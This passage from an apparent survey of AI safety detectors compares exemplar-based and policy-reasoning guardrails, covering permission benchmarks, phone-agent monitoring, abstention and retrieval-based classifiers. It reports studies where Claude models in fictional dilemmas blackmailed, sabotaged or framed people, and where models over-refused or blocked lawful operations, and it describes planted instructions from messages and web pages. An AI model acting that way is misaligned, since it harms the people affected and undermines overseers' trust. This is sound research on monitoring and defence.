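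### A limit on rules as well as exemplars

By the earlier calculation, if 30% of the people who send those words are authorised, a detector that sees only the words is wrong at least 30% of the time, or 42% if it copies the nearest stored label. The 30% minimum also applies to a detector that reasons from a policy but doesn't have the contract. SafePyramid's exception rules are easier in this respect because the conversation usually contains the evidence needed to apply them.

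Written reasoning can at least show which fact is missing. *Privacy Reasoning in Ambiguous Contexts* (2025) examines how language models decide whether to share information and identifies missing context as a major obstacle. The models' explanations revealed what was ambiguous, and supplying that context raised precision by up to 13.3% and recall by up to 22.3%. A nearest-neighbour score of 0.5 does not even show that a fact is missing, since an unusual request could produce the same score.

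### How people and models use context

*CASE-Bench* (Sun, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people judge the same query differently in different contexts. The contexts were based on contextual integrity, a theory that whether a flow of information is appropriate depends on who sends what to whom and on what terms. Context significantly affected people's judgments. Language models often disagreed with people, and commercial models did so particularly in safe contexts, probably because they were too cautious.

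*CASE-Bench*, as described on Stanford AIMS Lab's page, pairs each of 450 harmful-looking queries with one safe and one unsafe context, and about 21 crowd workers judged each combination. Seven models from 2023 and 2024 agreed with most of the workers on between 78% (GPT-4o) and 89% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) of the 900 combinations.

A model that ignored context would be right half the time if people gave opposite verdicts on every pair. If they gave the same verdict on both members of a fifth of the pairs, it could be right up to 60% of the time. The models were probably using the context, though imperfectly.

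### Context changes similarity too

Medin and Shoben (1988), in *Context and Structure in Conceptual Combination*, found that context also changes which things people consider similar. They gave 46 students 16 sets of three adjectives, such as white, grey and black. Each student saw a set with one of three nouns and chose the most similar pair.

| Noun | White and grey most similar | Grey and black most similar |
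|---|---|---|
| Hair | 73% | 27% |
| Cloud | 43% | 57% |
| Bear | 23% | 77% |

Judging by the percentages, there were only 14 to 17 students per noun, so the majority for clouds was 8 of 14. But the choices shifted by at least 20 percentage points between nouns for 13 of the 16 sets, which is much stronger evidence than the result for clouds alone. Medin and Shoben suggest people use causal knowledge, since grey and black clouds both signal a storm. White and grey hair are presumably both signs of age.

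If an embedding gives each colour one fixed list of numbers, grey can't be closer to white for hair and closer to black for clouds. Current embedding models partly avoid this because they process whole phrases, so "grey hair" and "grey cloud" can each have a suitable position. But the models can adjust only to context that is in the text.

Even when the embedded text includes the context, the embedding has to weight it correctly. In another experiment, Medin and Shoben found that a property can be equally true of two things but matter more to one. Being curved, for example, matters more to a boomerang than to a banana. Similarly, it matters a great deal whether a customer list is sent outside the company, but hardly at all whether a public price list is. A similarity measure that gives destination one fixed weight will be wrong for one of them.

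### Changing only the permission

*Same Operation, Different Permission* (Jing, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark close to the authorised variant. Each of its 50 scenarios places one operation, such as a refund, in two lawful and two forbidden contexts. The request and the policy stay the same, and only the evidence of permission changes. For example, a delegation may be active in one context and revoked in another. Three security experts labelled the 200 contexts independently, and all three agreed on 186.

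Eight detectors judged 160 of these cases, half of them lawful. Two policy-reasoning detectors, gpt-oss-safeguard and Qwen3.5-27B with step-by-step reasoning, got every case right. The cases come from only 40 scenarios, so the true error rate of these two detectors could still be a few percent. Three weaker detectors allowed 6 to 17 of the forbidden operations and blocked 8 to 15 of the lawful ones.

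Qwen3Guard, which applies a fixed list of content categories, allowed all 80 lawful operations and 72 of the 80 forbidden ones. Its accuracy was 55%, barely better than the 50% it would get by always allowing the operation. *Deny Without Disabling* (2026) uses a stricter measure that gives credit only when both members of a pair come out right:

C = (1 − D) · A

D is 1 if the prohibited action happens, and A is 1 if the authorised action succeeds. A detector that allows everything or blocks everything scores 0. If we pair each forbidden case in Jing and colleagues' test with a lawful one from the same scenario, Qwen3Guard gets 8 of 80 pairs (10%) right.

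Counting only prevented harm can also hide a broken detector. In one set-up, a smaller model had to return its findings in a structured format, and software blocked the operation whenever it couldn't read the answer. The detector blocked all 80 forbidden operations, but 58 of them were blocked because the answers were unreadable, and it allowed only 10 of the 80 lawful operations. After Jing and colleagues forced the output into a valid format, the detector still blocked every forbidden operation and allowed 71 of the lawful ones.

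A second test used 1,215 requests from OpenFGA and Cedar, two systems in which programmers write permissions as formal rules. Qwen3.5-27B was right on 99.1% of them and gpt-oss-safeguard on only 84.2%, mostly because it denied 174 of the 767 lawful requests. In one case it denied an employee access to an expense she had submitted because it missed that submitters are also editors and editors are also viewers. The permission systems supplied the correct answers, so a company that already keeps its permissions in this form can query the system directly instead of asking a language model.

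Extra context doesn't help if a detector responds to the wrong part of it. *Influence Is Not Authority* describes a payment to Alice, whose account number comes either from the user or from a legitimate banking tool. Across 24 such cases, moving the needed detail from the user's message to the tool shifted the guardrail's score further towards "attack", on average, than making the action unauthorised, for example by paying Mallory instead. The score measured where information came from rather than who permitted the payment.

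### When permission conflicts with training

A policy-reasoning detector can also receive the right facts and rules and still give them too little weight. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 language models as safety judges, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both since replaced by newer models. It kept the prompts fixed and changed the definition of "unsafe". One definition made any mention of self-harm safe and any mention of sexual content unsafe, and another made even neutral questions about sensitive topics unsafe. On a multilingual set, the judges changed about 5% of their verdicts when they should have changed more than 15%.

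The judges understood the definitions better than these figures suggest. When Alloula and colleagues replaced "safe" and "unsafe" with "1" and "2" and removed all mention of safety, the judges changed more than twice as many verdicts. Most judges also easily followed an absurd rule that only ball sports were unsafe. Their learned sense of what is harmful seems to have overridden definitions that conflicted with it.

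Two detectors may have done so well on the permission scenarios because requests such as refunds and file transfers don't sound harmful, so a model can readily classify them as harmless when there is evidence that someone authorised them. Permission might have less effect when the request itself sounds dangerous, as in an authorised attempt to break into a company's own network. Testing this would require scenarios that vary both the permission and how dangerous the request sounds.

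### A record of what the user allowed

When an agent operates a phone, evidence about permission may appear many steps before the action it concerns. *MobileGrail* (Zhang, Li and Chen, 2026) describes a detector that records this evidence and is small enough to run on the phone. The detector checks each proposed action using the user's request, the current screen, up to three previous steps and the recorded evidence.

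One part of the record lists what the user authorised, including details the agent has looked up. It separately lists any instructions from messages or web pages that the user did not authorise, so that the detector doesn't later mistake them for the user's wishes. The other part lists what the agent has already done, which matters if the user authorised an action that may be done only once.

In one example, the user asks the agent to send $30 to Daniel. The agent finds Daniel's number in WhatsApp at step 2, selects a different recipient at step 6 and enters the amount at step 7. At step 8 it presses "Send", which only opens a confirmation screen, and at step 9 it presses "Confirm", which transfers the money. By step 6 the WhatsApp screen is no longer among the recent steps, but the record still contains Daniel's number.

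MobileGrail gives two verdicts on each action. It should label an action "unsafe" only if that action itself commits the violation, as step 9 does. It may "block" once the evidence justifies stopping, here at step 6, and must block by step 9. Older detectors often use a single label for both purposes, which can teach them that opening a banking app is itself unsafe.

Zhang, Li and Chen built an environment of 32 apps to train the detector, and it records the actual effect of every action. A larger model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, wrote example records and verdicts for training, and reinforcement learning then improved the detector's timing. The test set has 210 harmful runs, each paired with a harmless run that carries out the same operations. The harmless run has permission or, where no permission could make the operations acceptable, uses harmless content. The table shows the results in percent.

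| Detector | Violations caught | Violations allowed | Called unsafe too early | Blocked too early | Harmless runs blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 95.5 | 3.4 | 20.3 | 13.4 | 7.6 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 87.2 | 10.0 | 17.9 | 20.3 | 8.1 |
| OS-Sentinel, running on Kimi-K2.6 | 39.3 | 60.7 | 36.9 | 22.4 | 57.1 |
| Qwen3.5-2B before training | 64.5 | 34.1 | 64.1 | 58.6 | 75.7 |
| MobileGrail, built on Qwen3.5-2B | 76.2 | 20.3 | 16.6 | 5.2 | 15.7 |

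The first column, the effective intervention rate, is the share of violating actions that a detector both labels unsafe and blocks. The second, the missed intervention rate, is the share it allows. These two rates don't always add up to 100%, because a detector can block an action while labelling it safe. The two "too early" columns give the share of violations for which the detector labelled an earlier action unsafe, or blocked one, before the evidence justified it. The last column is the share of harmless runs in which the detector blocked at least one action.

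OS-Sentinel, an older detector that looks for signs of risk, blocked 57% of the harmless runs. The same underlying model blocked 8% when given a detailed policy about authorisation. That policy also included worked examples and rules for particular apps, so the focus on authorisation may not explain the whole difference. MobileGrail still blocked about one harmless run in six, though ordinary phone use would probably involve fewer actions that look like violations. It caught 76.0% of violations on apps absent from its training and 76.7% on familiar ones.

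In a separate live test with 110 tasks, adding MobileGrail to an agent reduced fully successful attacks from 13 to 3 and raised completed tasks from 48 to 58. Partly successful attacks rose from 12 to 18, because the benchmark counts an attack interrupted before its last step as partly successful.

### Thirty-five pairs

Zhang, Li and Chen tested how much the record helped by training versions of the detector without parts of the record. They trained these versions without reinforcement learning and used labels from a different model, GPT-5.6-Luna, so the version with the full record has different scores from the main detector. The last column covers 35 pairs of runs in which the same action was a violation in one run and authorised in the other. To get a pair right, a detector had to block the violation and allow the authorised action.

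| Record | Violations caught (%) | Violations allowed (%) | Harmless runs blocked (%) | Pairs right, of 35 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full record | 82.8 | 13.4 | 20.5 | 22 |
| No list of completed actions | 80.7 | 16.6 | 25.2 | 18 |
| No account of what the user allowed | 73.1 | 25.5 | 31.9 | 7 |
| No record | 72.8 | 25.5 | 35.7 | 7 |
| Free-form summary in place of that account | 77.6 | 19.3 | 23.8 | 18 |

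Flipping a coin for each verdict would get about 9 of the 35 pairs right, so without the account of what the user allowed, the detector did no better than guessing. With so few pairs, the true rate could plausibly be from 46% to 77% with the full record and from 10% to 36% without that account. Because these ranges don't overlap, the account very probably helps, but by how much is uncertain. Differences as small as that between 22 and 18 pairs could easily be due to chance.

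The free-form summary recovered most of the gain, so remembering earlier steps seems to matter more than the format of the record. But on the larger set of violations, the structured record caught 5.2 percentage points more than the summary, a statistically significant difference.

These pairs are a little easier than the office case. The actions match, but the user's requests may differ, because permission in the harmless run usually comes from a reworded request, which every version of the detector still received. In the office case the requests are identical too, so the evidence of permission must come from elsewhere.

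### Storing cases for each circumstance

An exemplar theorist can reply that the detector needs better features. If it represents authorisation and its reference bank includes both authorised and unauthorised cases, similarity can separate the two, as in the earlier example where authorisation was a third feature.

The number of stored cases a detector needs depends on how the facts combine. Suppose a transfer is lawful only if five conditions hold: a contract covers the data, the right person signed it, it is still in force, it covers this recipient, and the employee has not already used a one-time permission. These conditions can hold or fail in 2⁵ = 32 combinations, but six stored cases are enough for a detector that copies the label of the most similar case. One is the lawful case, and the other five each fail a different condition. A request that fails three conditions differs from the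 lawful case on three facts but from the nearest harmful case on only two, so the detector flags it.

When a rule requires k conditions to all hold, k + 1 cases are enough for each kind of request. The detector needs the most cases when changing any one condition reverses the verdict. Every combination's nearest neighbours then have the opposite label, so the detector needs all 2ᵏ cases, which is 32 for five conditions and 1,024 for ten. Real policies probably fall between these extremes, because exceptions can have their own exceptions.

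These small numbers depend on the facts being coded correctly as separate features of equal weight. If the builder adds the contract to the text and embeds everything together, "the contract covers client data" and "the contract does not cover client data" may get nearly identical embeddings. Separating them could take far more examples, since the verdict changes over a very short distance.

Some of the facts are also relations between two values, such as whether the recipient's phone number matches the one the user chose. No stored example can contain every authorised number, so the phone detector needs the result of that comparison as a feature. Another program or a language model has to make the comparison before the search begins.

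This makes the defence valid in principle, but it loses much of the appeal of exemplars. Whoever picks those five features has already stated the conditions of a rule, and the stored cases only show how to combine them. Exemplars would still be useful where people can name the relevant facts, such as how unusual a transfer is for someone in a given job, but can't say exactly how to weigh them. Neither of these permission benchmarks included a detector that searches stored cases, so it is unclear how well this would work with real requests.

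### Who vouches for the permission

A detector also has to determine whether a claimed permission is real. Suppose an employee adds, "My contract lets me keep it." Exemplar matching and rule reasoning can both take that sentence into account, but a thief could falsely make the same claim.

Suppose 100 people send the office request, and the 30 who are authorised all add the sentence. A detector that allows requests containing it and flags the rest makes no mistakes if no thief adds the sentence, and 7 mistakes if 7 of the 70 thieves do. Once more than 30 thieves add it, flagging everyone produces fewer mistakes, and the lowest possible error rate is 30% again.

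MobileGrail's instructions tell it not to trust claims of permission in messages, web pages or documents unless the user has clearly authorised the action. Even a user's instruction to "do what Ella tells you" doesn't authorise a transfer to Ella's account. The detector does treat the user's own request as a source of permission, although the user can't authorise harm to others. That makes sense when the user owns the phone and the money, but the office agent's user may be the thief, and asking for the company's data doesn't show that the user has a right to it.

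In Jing and colleagues' scenarios, the detectors received evidence of permission and had to decide what it allowed, without having to check whether it was forged. Even when the evidence is genuine, it can be unclear who has the power to approve something. Two of the 200 contexts were lawful according to the experts but undecided under a stricter formal reading, because of who had issued the approval.

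For the office agent, confirmation should come from whoever controls the data, through a record that the requester can't edit, such as the company's contract database or a manager's separate approval. The detector also needs a reliable way to identify the requester, or a thief could pass as a colleague who has permission. The detector should check the record just before the agent sends the file, because a contract that covered the list on Monday may have ended by Friday.

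## Kinds of harm not seen before

The last variant of the office request asks the agent to write fifty invented customer reviews of a rival. Every case in the detector's reference bank and every rule in its policy concerns customer data or where it goes. The verdict therefore depends on how the detector handles a request that neither the cases nor the rules cover.

### When nothing stored is near

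In the two-feature model, the reviews got a P(harmful) of 0.02, although their summed similarity to the three stored cases was only 0.10. This confidence comes from the exponential formula. With one harmful exemplar at distance d₁ and one harmless exemplar at distance d₂,

P(harmful) = 1 / (1 + exp(c · (d₁ − d₂)))

P(harmful) depends only on the difference between the two distances. At c = 6, distances of 0.5 and 0 give a P(harmful) of 0.05, and so do distances of 100.5 and 100. A higher sensitivity makes the problem worse. At c = 12, the summed similarity of the reviews falls to 0.005 and P(harmful) to 0.001, so the model's output becomes more extreme as the similarity it is based on shrinks.

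kNNGuard weights its neighbours by 1/d, which is less extreme. If a request is about equally far from all 13 neighbours, they get nearly equal weights, and the score is roughly the harmful share of the 13. With three harmful neighbours it would be about 0.23, but which cases happen to be slightly closer may have little to do with harm.

People don't always classify a new item with the examples nearest to it. Conaway and Kurtz (2017), in *Similar to the category, but not the exemplars*, taught 30 students to sort squares that varied in size and shading. One category might contain small dark squares and large light ones, and the other small light ones. Nobody saw large dark squares until the test. The central large dark square was on average 1.67 units from the first category's examples and 3 units from the second's, so an exemplar model predicts the first category. Twenty students mostly chose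 that category, but nine put at least six of the nine large dark squares in the second. They may have noticed that size and shading go together in opposite ways in the two categories. People also extend a rule to distant items whose nearest neighbour is an exception. Denton, Kruschke and Erickson (2008), in *Rule-based extrapolation*, call this a continuing challenge for exemplar models.

Suppose a detector has stored two harmless cases, staff opening staff files and contractors opening contractor files, and one harmful case, a contractor opening a staff file. A staff member then asks for a contractor file. If each mismatch multiplies similarity by 0.2, the request has a similarity of 0.2 to each harmless case and 0.04 to the harmful one, so P(harmful) is 0.04 / 0.44 = 0.09. Someone who had inferred that people may open only their own group's files would flag the request, while someone who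 had inferred that contractors may not open staff files would allow it. Both rules fit all three stored cases, so the cases alone can't determine which answer is right.

### Declining to judge

One remedy is to let the detector abstain and pass the request to a person. Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, distinguish two reasons for abstaining. Ambiguity rejection is for cases where the model can't determine the right label, such as when a feature is missing. Novelty rejection, also called distance rejection, is for cases too different from the training examples. The authorised copy of the customer list is ambiguous because it is identical to a stored example of theft. The invented reviews are novel, and their score is 0.02, so a detector that abstains only when the score is near 0.5 would not pass them to a person.

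A novelty rule can use the summed similarity S:

verdict = abstain if S < t, otherwise the usual label

With t at 0.5, the detector judges the theft, whose S is 1.10, and abstains on the reviews. Hendrickx and colleagues point out that a filter like this works with any existing model and makes clear why the model gave no verdict. However, it doesn't use information about where the model tends to go wrong.

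The drawback is that most unfamiliar requests are harmless. In the two-feature model, a lunch order has the same features as the reviews, so its S is also 0.10 and the detector would send every lunch order to a person. Storing one lunch order as a harmless case stops this, but it also raises S for the reviews to 1.10, and the detector then allows them with a P(harmful) of 0.002. The detector can use distance to identify an unfamiliar request only if the request's features differ from those of familiar ones.

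Richer features would separate lunch orders from reviews, but many ordinary requests would still be far from any example in a small bank. Suppose an agent receives 10,000 requests a day, ten of which involve new kinds of harm, and the detector abstains on eight of the ten and on 5% of the rest. Reviewers would read about 500 harmless requests to find the eight. Ronchetti's results suggest that long prompts land far from a bank of short examples, so length alone might trigger many of these reviews. An attacker could also keep a request for a new kind of harm within the permitted distance by describing it in ordinary office language.

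The detector's owner can choose the threshold in several ways. *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (2025) describes methods that assign penalties to errors and abstentions, methods that fix the share of cases the model must decide, and methods that set the error rate allowed on those cases. To predict the result of a choice, the owner has to estimate how often the detector will be wrong, and past data is a poor guide to errors on new kinds of harm.

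### Adding examples after the fact

A company can also wait for the first cases of a new harm and add them to the bank. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Class-RAG*, tested this approach at Meta. Their detector uses embedding similarity to find the two nearest safe and two nearest unsafe examples in a library of labelled prompts. A Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters, which they fine-tuned for the task, then classifies the new prompt using these examples and a short explanation of each label. The score is the probability that the model answers "unsafe".

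All the tests used prompts for image generators rather than agent requests. On new prompts from the dataset that supplied its training data and library, Class-RAG achieved an area under the precision-recall curve of 1.000, but the same Llama model fine-tuned without a library did equally well. On an unfamiliar dataset, I2P++, Class-RAG scored only 0.229. About 16% of the prompts in I2P++ are unsafe, so guessing would score about 0.16.

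Chen and colleagues then added up to 1,691 examples from I2P++ and a second outside dataset, Unsafe Diffusion, without retraining the model. The table shows the area under the precision-recall curve.

| Examples added | I2P++ | Unsafe Diffusion |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.229 | 0.917 |
| 212 | 0.548 | 0.966 |
| 425 | 0.634 | 0.973 |
| 850 | 0.685 | 0.977 |
| 1,691 | 0.791 | 0.985 |

Chen and colleagues chose the first 212 examples by clustering the larger set, and these produced more than half of the gain on I2P++. Scores were still rising at the largest set size.

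The model did worse with unrelated examples than with none. It scored 0.377 on I2P++ and 0.959 on Unsafe Diffusion with no examples, compared with 0.229 and 0.917 when it received the four nearest from the original library. This supports a milder distance limit, in which the detector drops distant examples but still gives a verdict.

The size of the improvement on I2P++ should be treated with caution because all of its unsafe prompts come from one collection and its safe prompts are captions from COCO, a set of ordinary photographs. The added examples may have helped the model recognize the style of a caption as well as the absence of harm. They also came from the same two datasets as the test prompts. The experiment therefore shows how well a detector can catch up once somebody has noticed a new harm, such as the invented reviews, and collected examples of it. Chen and colleagues say catching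 up takes minutes to hours, compared with days to weeks for retraining.

### Reversing the labels

Chen and colleagues tested how much the model relied on its examples by swapping every label in the original library, removing the explanations and rerunning the familiar test prompts. The verdict flipped from safe to unsafe on 99.49% of the 8,184 safe prompts, but from unsafe to safe on only 12.29% of the 9,076 unsafe prompts.

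Class-RAG reversed most of its verdicts on safe prompts, nearly as many as if it had simply copied the labels of the nearest examples. It reversed few on unsafe prompts, where a detector that ignored the library would have reversed none. Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to Llama 3's safety training, which they think left the model with its own memory of unsafe content. The figures fit a detector that flags a prompt if its nearest examples are labeled "unsafe" or if the text itself looks harmful.

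If that is right, adding harmful examples should work well for extending such a detector to invented reviews. Adding harmless examples to correct false alarms may help much less, at least for requests that look harmful. The model had also trained on correctly labeled prompts from the same dataset, so on an unfamiliar harm it would have less knowledge to counter a wrong label in the library.

### Turning reported mistakes into rules

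Later systems, such as *Membrane*, store more than labelled cases. *LiSA* (Kim, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) compares storing cases with storing rules drawn from them. In the LiSA system, users report a detector's mistakes, and a larger language model turns the reports into general rules, for example that people in confidential jobs may still share public information. Where similar reports have opposite labels, the system adds narrower, local rules.

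The detector uses a general rule only after enough cases have supported it. If a rule has been right s times and wrong f times, its confidence is a low quantile of the Beta(1 + s, 1 + f) distribution, which describes how accurate the rule might really be. At the 10% quantile, a rule that was right in its only case has a confidence of 0.32, and one that was right in all ten of its cases has a confidence of 0.81. When no stored rule applies, the original detector decides alone. This avoids having to ask a person, but the detector still misses the kinds of harm it missed before.

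Kim and colleagues simulated this process on two privacy benchmarks and AgentHarm. The table shows the average F1 on held-out cases, including runs in which some reports were mislabeled.

| What the system stores | All reports correct | 10% wrong | 20% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.818 | 0.818 | 0.818 |
| Past cases | 0.891 | 0.878 | 0.863 |
| General rules | 0.936 | 0.882 | 0.857 |
| General and local rules, with the confidence check | 0.962 | 0.933 | 0.917 |

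When the reports were correct, general rules transferred better to new cases than the reported cases did. The rules lost that advantage when 20% of the reports were mislabelled, probably because a mislabelled case causes errors only on similar requests, while a bad rule can cause errors on many. The confidence check prevented much of the damage. Without it, the full system's F1 at that error rate was 0.854.

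The held-out cases came from the same benchmarks as the reports and mostly involved the same kinds of harm. The results therefore don't show, for example, that a rule learned from data leaks would help with invented reviews.

### What counts as a vehicle

A written rule covers a new case only if the rule's terms apply to that case. In 1958 the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart gave the example of a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule clearly covers cars, but it is unclear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates or toy cars. Hart called the clear cases the core of the rule and the doubtful ones its penumbra, where a judge has to choose because the wording doesn't settle the question. Lon Fuller replied that even the clear cases depend on the rule's purpose. A military truck mounted on a pedestal as a war memorial is a vehicle, but a ban meant to keep the park quiet and safe may not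 be a reason to forbid it.

The office policy bans sending customer data outside the company. Fake reviews contain no customer data, so they are not even a borderline case. A broader rule against deceiving the public would cover them, but it would also have more borderline cases, including exaggerated advertisements and fake reviews written to test a website. Knowing the rule's purpose helps with the test reviews, since no customer will read them. Defining every term precisely would reduce the doubt, but the models tested on SafePyramid did badly with unfamiliar definitions.

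Courts also decide new cases by comparing them with old ones, but legal scholars disagree about whether this is a different method from applying rules. Edward Levi, in *An Introduction to Legal Reasoning* (1949), described it as reasoning by example, in which a judge sees a similarity between two cases, states the rule behind the first and applies it to the second. Larry Alexander argued in *Constrained by Precedent* (1989) that only the rule can bind later judges, because any two cases are alike in some respects and different in others, which is close to Goodman's objection to similarity. Cass Sunstein, in *On Analogical Reasoning* (1993), defended analogy partly because judges can agree on a result without agreeing on a full theory of it. For a detector, this suggests using stored decisions to settle a rule's doubtful cases, though a decision about test reviews would still help little with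 a harm that no rule covers.

### Policies from specialised domains

In *POLY-GUARD*, Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested 19 detectors on harms defined by more than 150 real policies in eight domains, such as finance, law and education. (The benchmark is separate from the guard model PolyGuard-7B.) They extracted over 1,000 rules from the policies and had language models write examples that broke each rule, then harmless counterparts on the same topics. The table shows F1, in percent, for six of the detectors in five areas.

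| Detector | Messaging | Finance | Law | Code generation | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian (3B) | 71.1 | 90.4 | 80.2 | 63.8 | 85.0 |
| WildGuard | 76.0 | 86.5 | 76.4 | 55.0 | 80.2 |
| GPT-4o, prompted as a detector | 76.8 | 85.9 | 71.0 | 49.0 | 83.9 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 62.1 | 58.5 | 56.6 | 39.0 | 83.5 |
| OpenAI's omni-moderation service | 22.0 | 16.6 | 8.9 | 0.3 | 59.1 |
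| Azure Content Safety | 20.2 | 0.0 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 3.3 |

Half of the cases are harmful, so flagging everything would again give an F1 of 67%. On code generation, even the best of the 19 detectors scored lower, at 64.0%. In law, Llama Guard 4's F1 and recall imply that it flagged about two-thirds of both the harmful and the harmless cases, which is no better than guessing.

Granite Guardian did better on finance than on messaging, so a specialised domain is not always harder for a detector. Kang and colleagues suggest this is because its training concentrated on formal business language. Many of the other detectors have built-in categories such as hate and violence, and a breach of a finance or legal policy may fit none of them. The results are therefore better evidence of gaps in what detectors have learned than of their ability to reason from a policy.

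Scores also varied widely within a domain. On examples from Instagram's rules, average F1 was 0.715 for hate speech but 0.273 for identity misrepresentation, the category much closer to a request to write as fifty invented customers. Retraining can raise such low scores. Between the first and fourth versions of Llama Guard, F1 on misinformation rose from 0.045 to 0.692. But F1 on hate speech fell from 0.777 in the third version to 0.734 in the fourth, so covering new harms may somewhat reduce accuracy on familiar ones.

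### Training on cases and training on reasons

A company can also train the agent's own model to behave well in situations it hasn't encountered. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, compared ways of doing this at Anthropic. They tested Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional dilemmas where it could pursue its goal through blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime, and it misbehaved 22% of the time.

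They first trained the model on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the assistant behaved well, and the rate fell only to 15%. It fell to about 3% when the assistant's answers also explained its ethical reasons, and to about 1% with nearly three times as much data. They then tried conversations in which the assistant advises a user who faces the dilemma. Training on 3 million tokens of these conversations matched the best earlier result, which took 85 million tokens, even though the assistant in them never had to act. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. When they left out a step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution, the company's statement of how Claude should behave, the rate was 19%.

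Training on dilemmas like the test did not reduce misbehaviour on separate automated audits, but the model trained on advice did better on them. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on test-like dilemmas, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5. Kutasov and colleagues warn that training on the test can hide a problem without fixing it. Their datasets differed in topic and format as well as in reasons, so the reasons may not explain the whole difference.

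These results are about how a model acts, so they apply only partly to detectors. The dilemmas measured harmful actions, so a model that refused to do anything would have had a perfect score, while a detector also has to let harmless requests through. What a model learns in training is also harder to inspect or edit than a written policy. But a model that has learned why deception is wrong may refuse to write the reviews before anyone has thought of a rule against them. A detector built on that model might flag them too, but because of its training rather than the policy.

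The separate audits are worth copying when testing detectors. Chen and colleagues added examples from two datasets to Class-RAG's library and measured the gain on those same two. After adding invented reviews to the office detector's bank or policy, a tester should also try a harm that appears in neither, such as forged invoices. If the detector improves only on reviews, the addition has helped it recognize that kind of harm but not other new ones.

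## Direct comparisons, costs and combined designs

Few studies seem to have tested a detector that relies on stored examples and one that reasons from a policy on the same requests. In the closest comparisons, one detector usually has an advantage in training data or tuning. Written reasoning is slow, so a builder may want to reserve it for requests that a faster detector has flagged. A builder can also give the reasoning detector past cases along with the rules.

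### Three detectors on the same prompts

In *COGNIT-Guard*, Chen (2026) compared three kinds of detector on 607 Chinese prompts about law and compliance, 238 of them harmless. Many of the harmless prompts, such as a question about whether posting radical slogans abroad is a crime, resemble harmful ones.

The simplest detector searches stored examples for similar wording and passes the results to a set of decision trees. CLM-8B turns the request and the safety criterion into separate embeddings and compares them. Laya-322M processes the request and the criterion together, so it can relate words in one to words in the other. The table shows the results before and after Chen trained the two models on prompts from the same benchmark.

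| Detector | Trained on this benchmark | Harmful prompts missed | Harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word matching with decision trees | Yes | 3.8% | 5.9% |
| CLM-8B, separate embeddings | No | 0.5% | 90.3% |
| Laya-322M, joint processing | No | 15.4% | 35.7% |
| CLM-8B, separate embeddings | Yes | 0.8% | 1.7% |
| Laya-322M, joint processing | Yes | 1.6% | 0.4% |

Before training, CLM-8B flagged nearly every prompt. A different threshold would have helped only a little, because its AUROC was 0.69, compared with 0.83 for Laya. After training, each model labelled 600 of the 607 prompts correctly, so processing the request and criterion together made little difference once there were enough labelled examples from the same source.

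These skills did not carry over to general harms. On 2,100 questions from another benchmark, SafetyBench-ZH, word matching was right 53% of the time and the trained Laya was right 57% of the time. Adding 458 examples of general harms to Laya's training raised its score to 65%. A detector that called every question safe would have scored 67%, because 1,406 of the questions are safe.

None of the three detectors writes out reasoning, so Chen's results don't show how a policy-reasoning detector would have done on the same prompts.

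### What makes a comparison unfair

Two detectors can judge the same texts under different policies. In Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, specialist classifiers, moderation services and two gpt-oss models judge three public datasets. Artificial Analysis wrote the instructions for the gpt-oss models itself and calls that part of the comparison exploratory. The specialist classifiers learned their own developers' categories, so when one disagrees with a dataset's label, it may be following a different policy correctly. (Artificial Analysis ran the benchmark in partnership with NVIDIA, which makes guard models, but says it carried out the analysis independently.)

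Tuning one detector and leaving the other at its default can also bias a comparison, because the result then partly reflects the tuning. Husain and Saha (2026) noted in *How To Use Decision Models for Evals* that people often leave a model at its default threshold of 0.50 without checking whether that suits the task. For example, a detector might score every harmful request between 0.30 and 0.45 and every harmless one below 0.20. It separates the two perfectly, but at a threshold of 0.50 it flags nothing.

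The models Husain and Saha tested are decision models, which return a scored verdict without generating text. *Benchmarking AI decision models against traditional guardrails* (Geada, Misiura and Cyril, 2026) compares one such model, Jev, with Red Hat's guardrails on safety performance, cost and delay. Jev processes the request and the criterion together, as Laya does, and doesn't search stored examples. The benchmark is therefore better evidence about how to get a fast verdict than about whether examples or rules work better.

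The choice of test data can change the ranking too. *Adversarial Prompt Evaluation* (2025) tested 15 defences on the same harmful and harmless datasets. Results varied considerably with the style of attack, and simple baselines were competitive with many advanced defences on unfamiliar data. A new detector's lead over older ones may therefore be much smaller on requests unlike those it was trained on.

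### The price of written reasoning

In *LPG*, Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026) measured how long detectors take to judge a case under a custom policy. They ran one case at a time on a single A100 GPU. The cases came from the GuardSet-X benchmark and a modified DynaBench, in which they shuffled the rules and added copies of some cases with the violated rule removed.

| Detector | GuardSet-X accuracy (%) | Altered DynaBench accuracy (%) | Average delay (seconds) |
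|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, direct answer | 75.60 | 63.05 | 0.24 |
| Qwen3-4B, written reasoning | 77.25 | 65.01 | 8.38 |
| GuardReasoner-8B | 63.16 | 57.66 | 4.02 |
| DynaGuard-8B | 81.65 | 71.82 | 1.30 |
| LPG | 96.85 | 72.19 | 0.75 |

Writing out its reasoning made the general model, Qwen3-4B, 35 times slower and raised its average accuracy by less than 2 percentage points. But accuracy understates the benefit. F1 on the altered DynaBench rose from 26.9% to 55.1%, probably because the model missed most violations when it answered directly.

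Reasoning also made the verdicts depend more on the rules. In a separate test, Li and colleagues removed the rule that each harmful case broke, so the correct verdict became "safe". Qwen3-4B gave that verdict 64% of the time when it answered directly and 82% when it reasoned first. DynaGuard-8B, a model trained to follow custom policies, gave it only 36% of the time. Reordering the rules on GuardSet-X lowered DynaGuard-8B's accuracy by 7 points but barely changed the reasoning model's.

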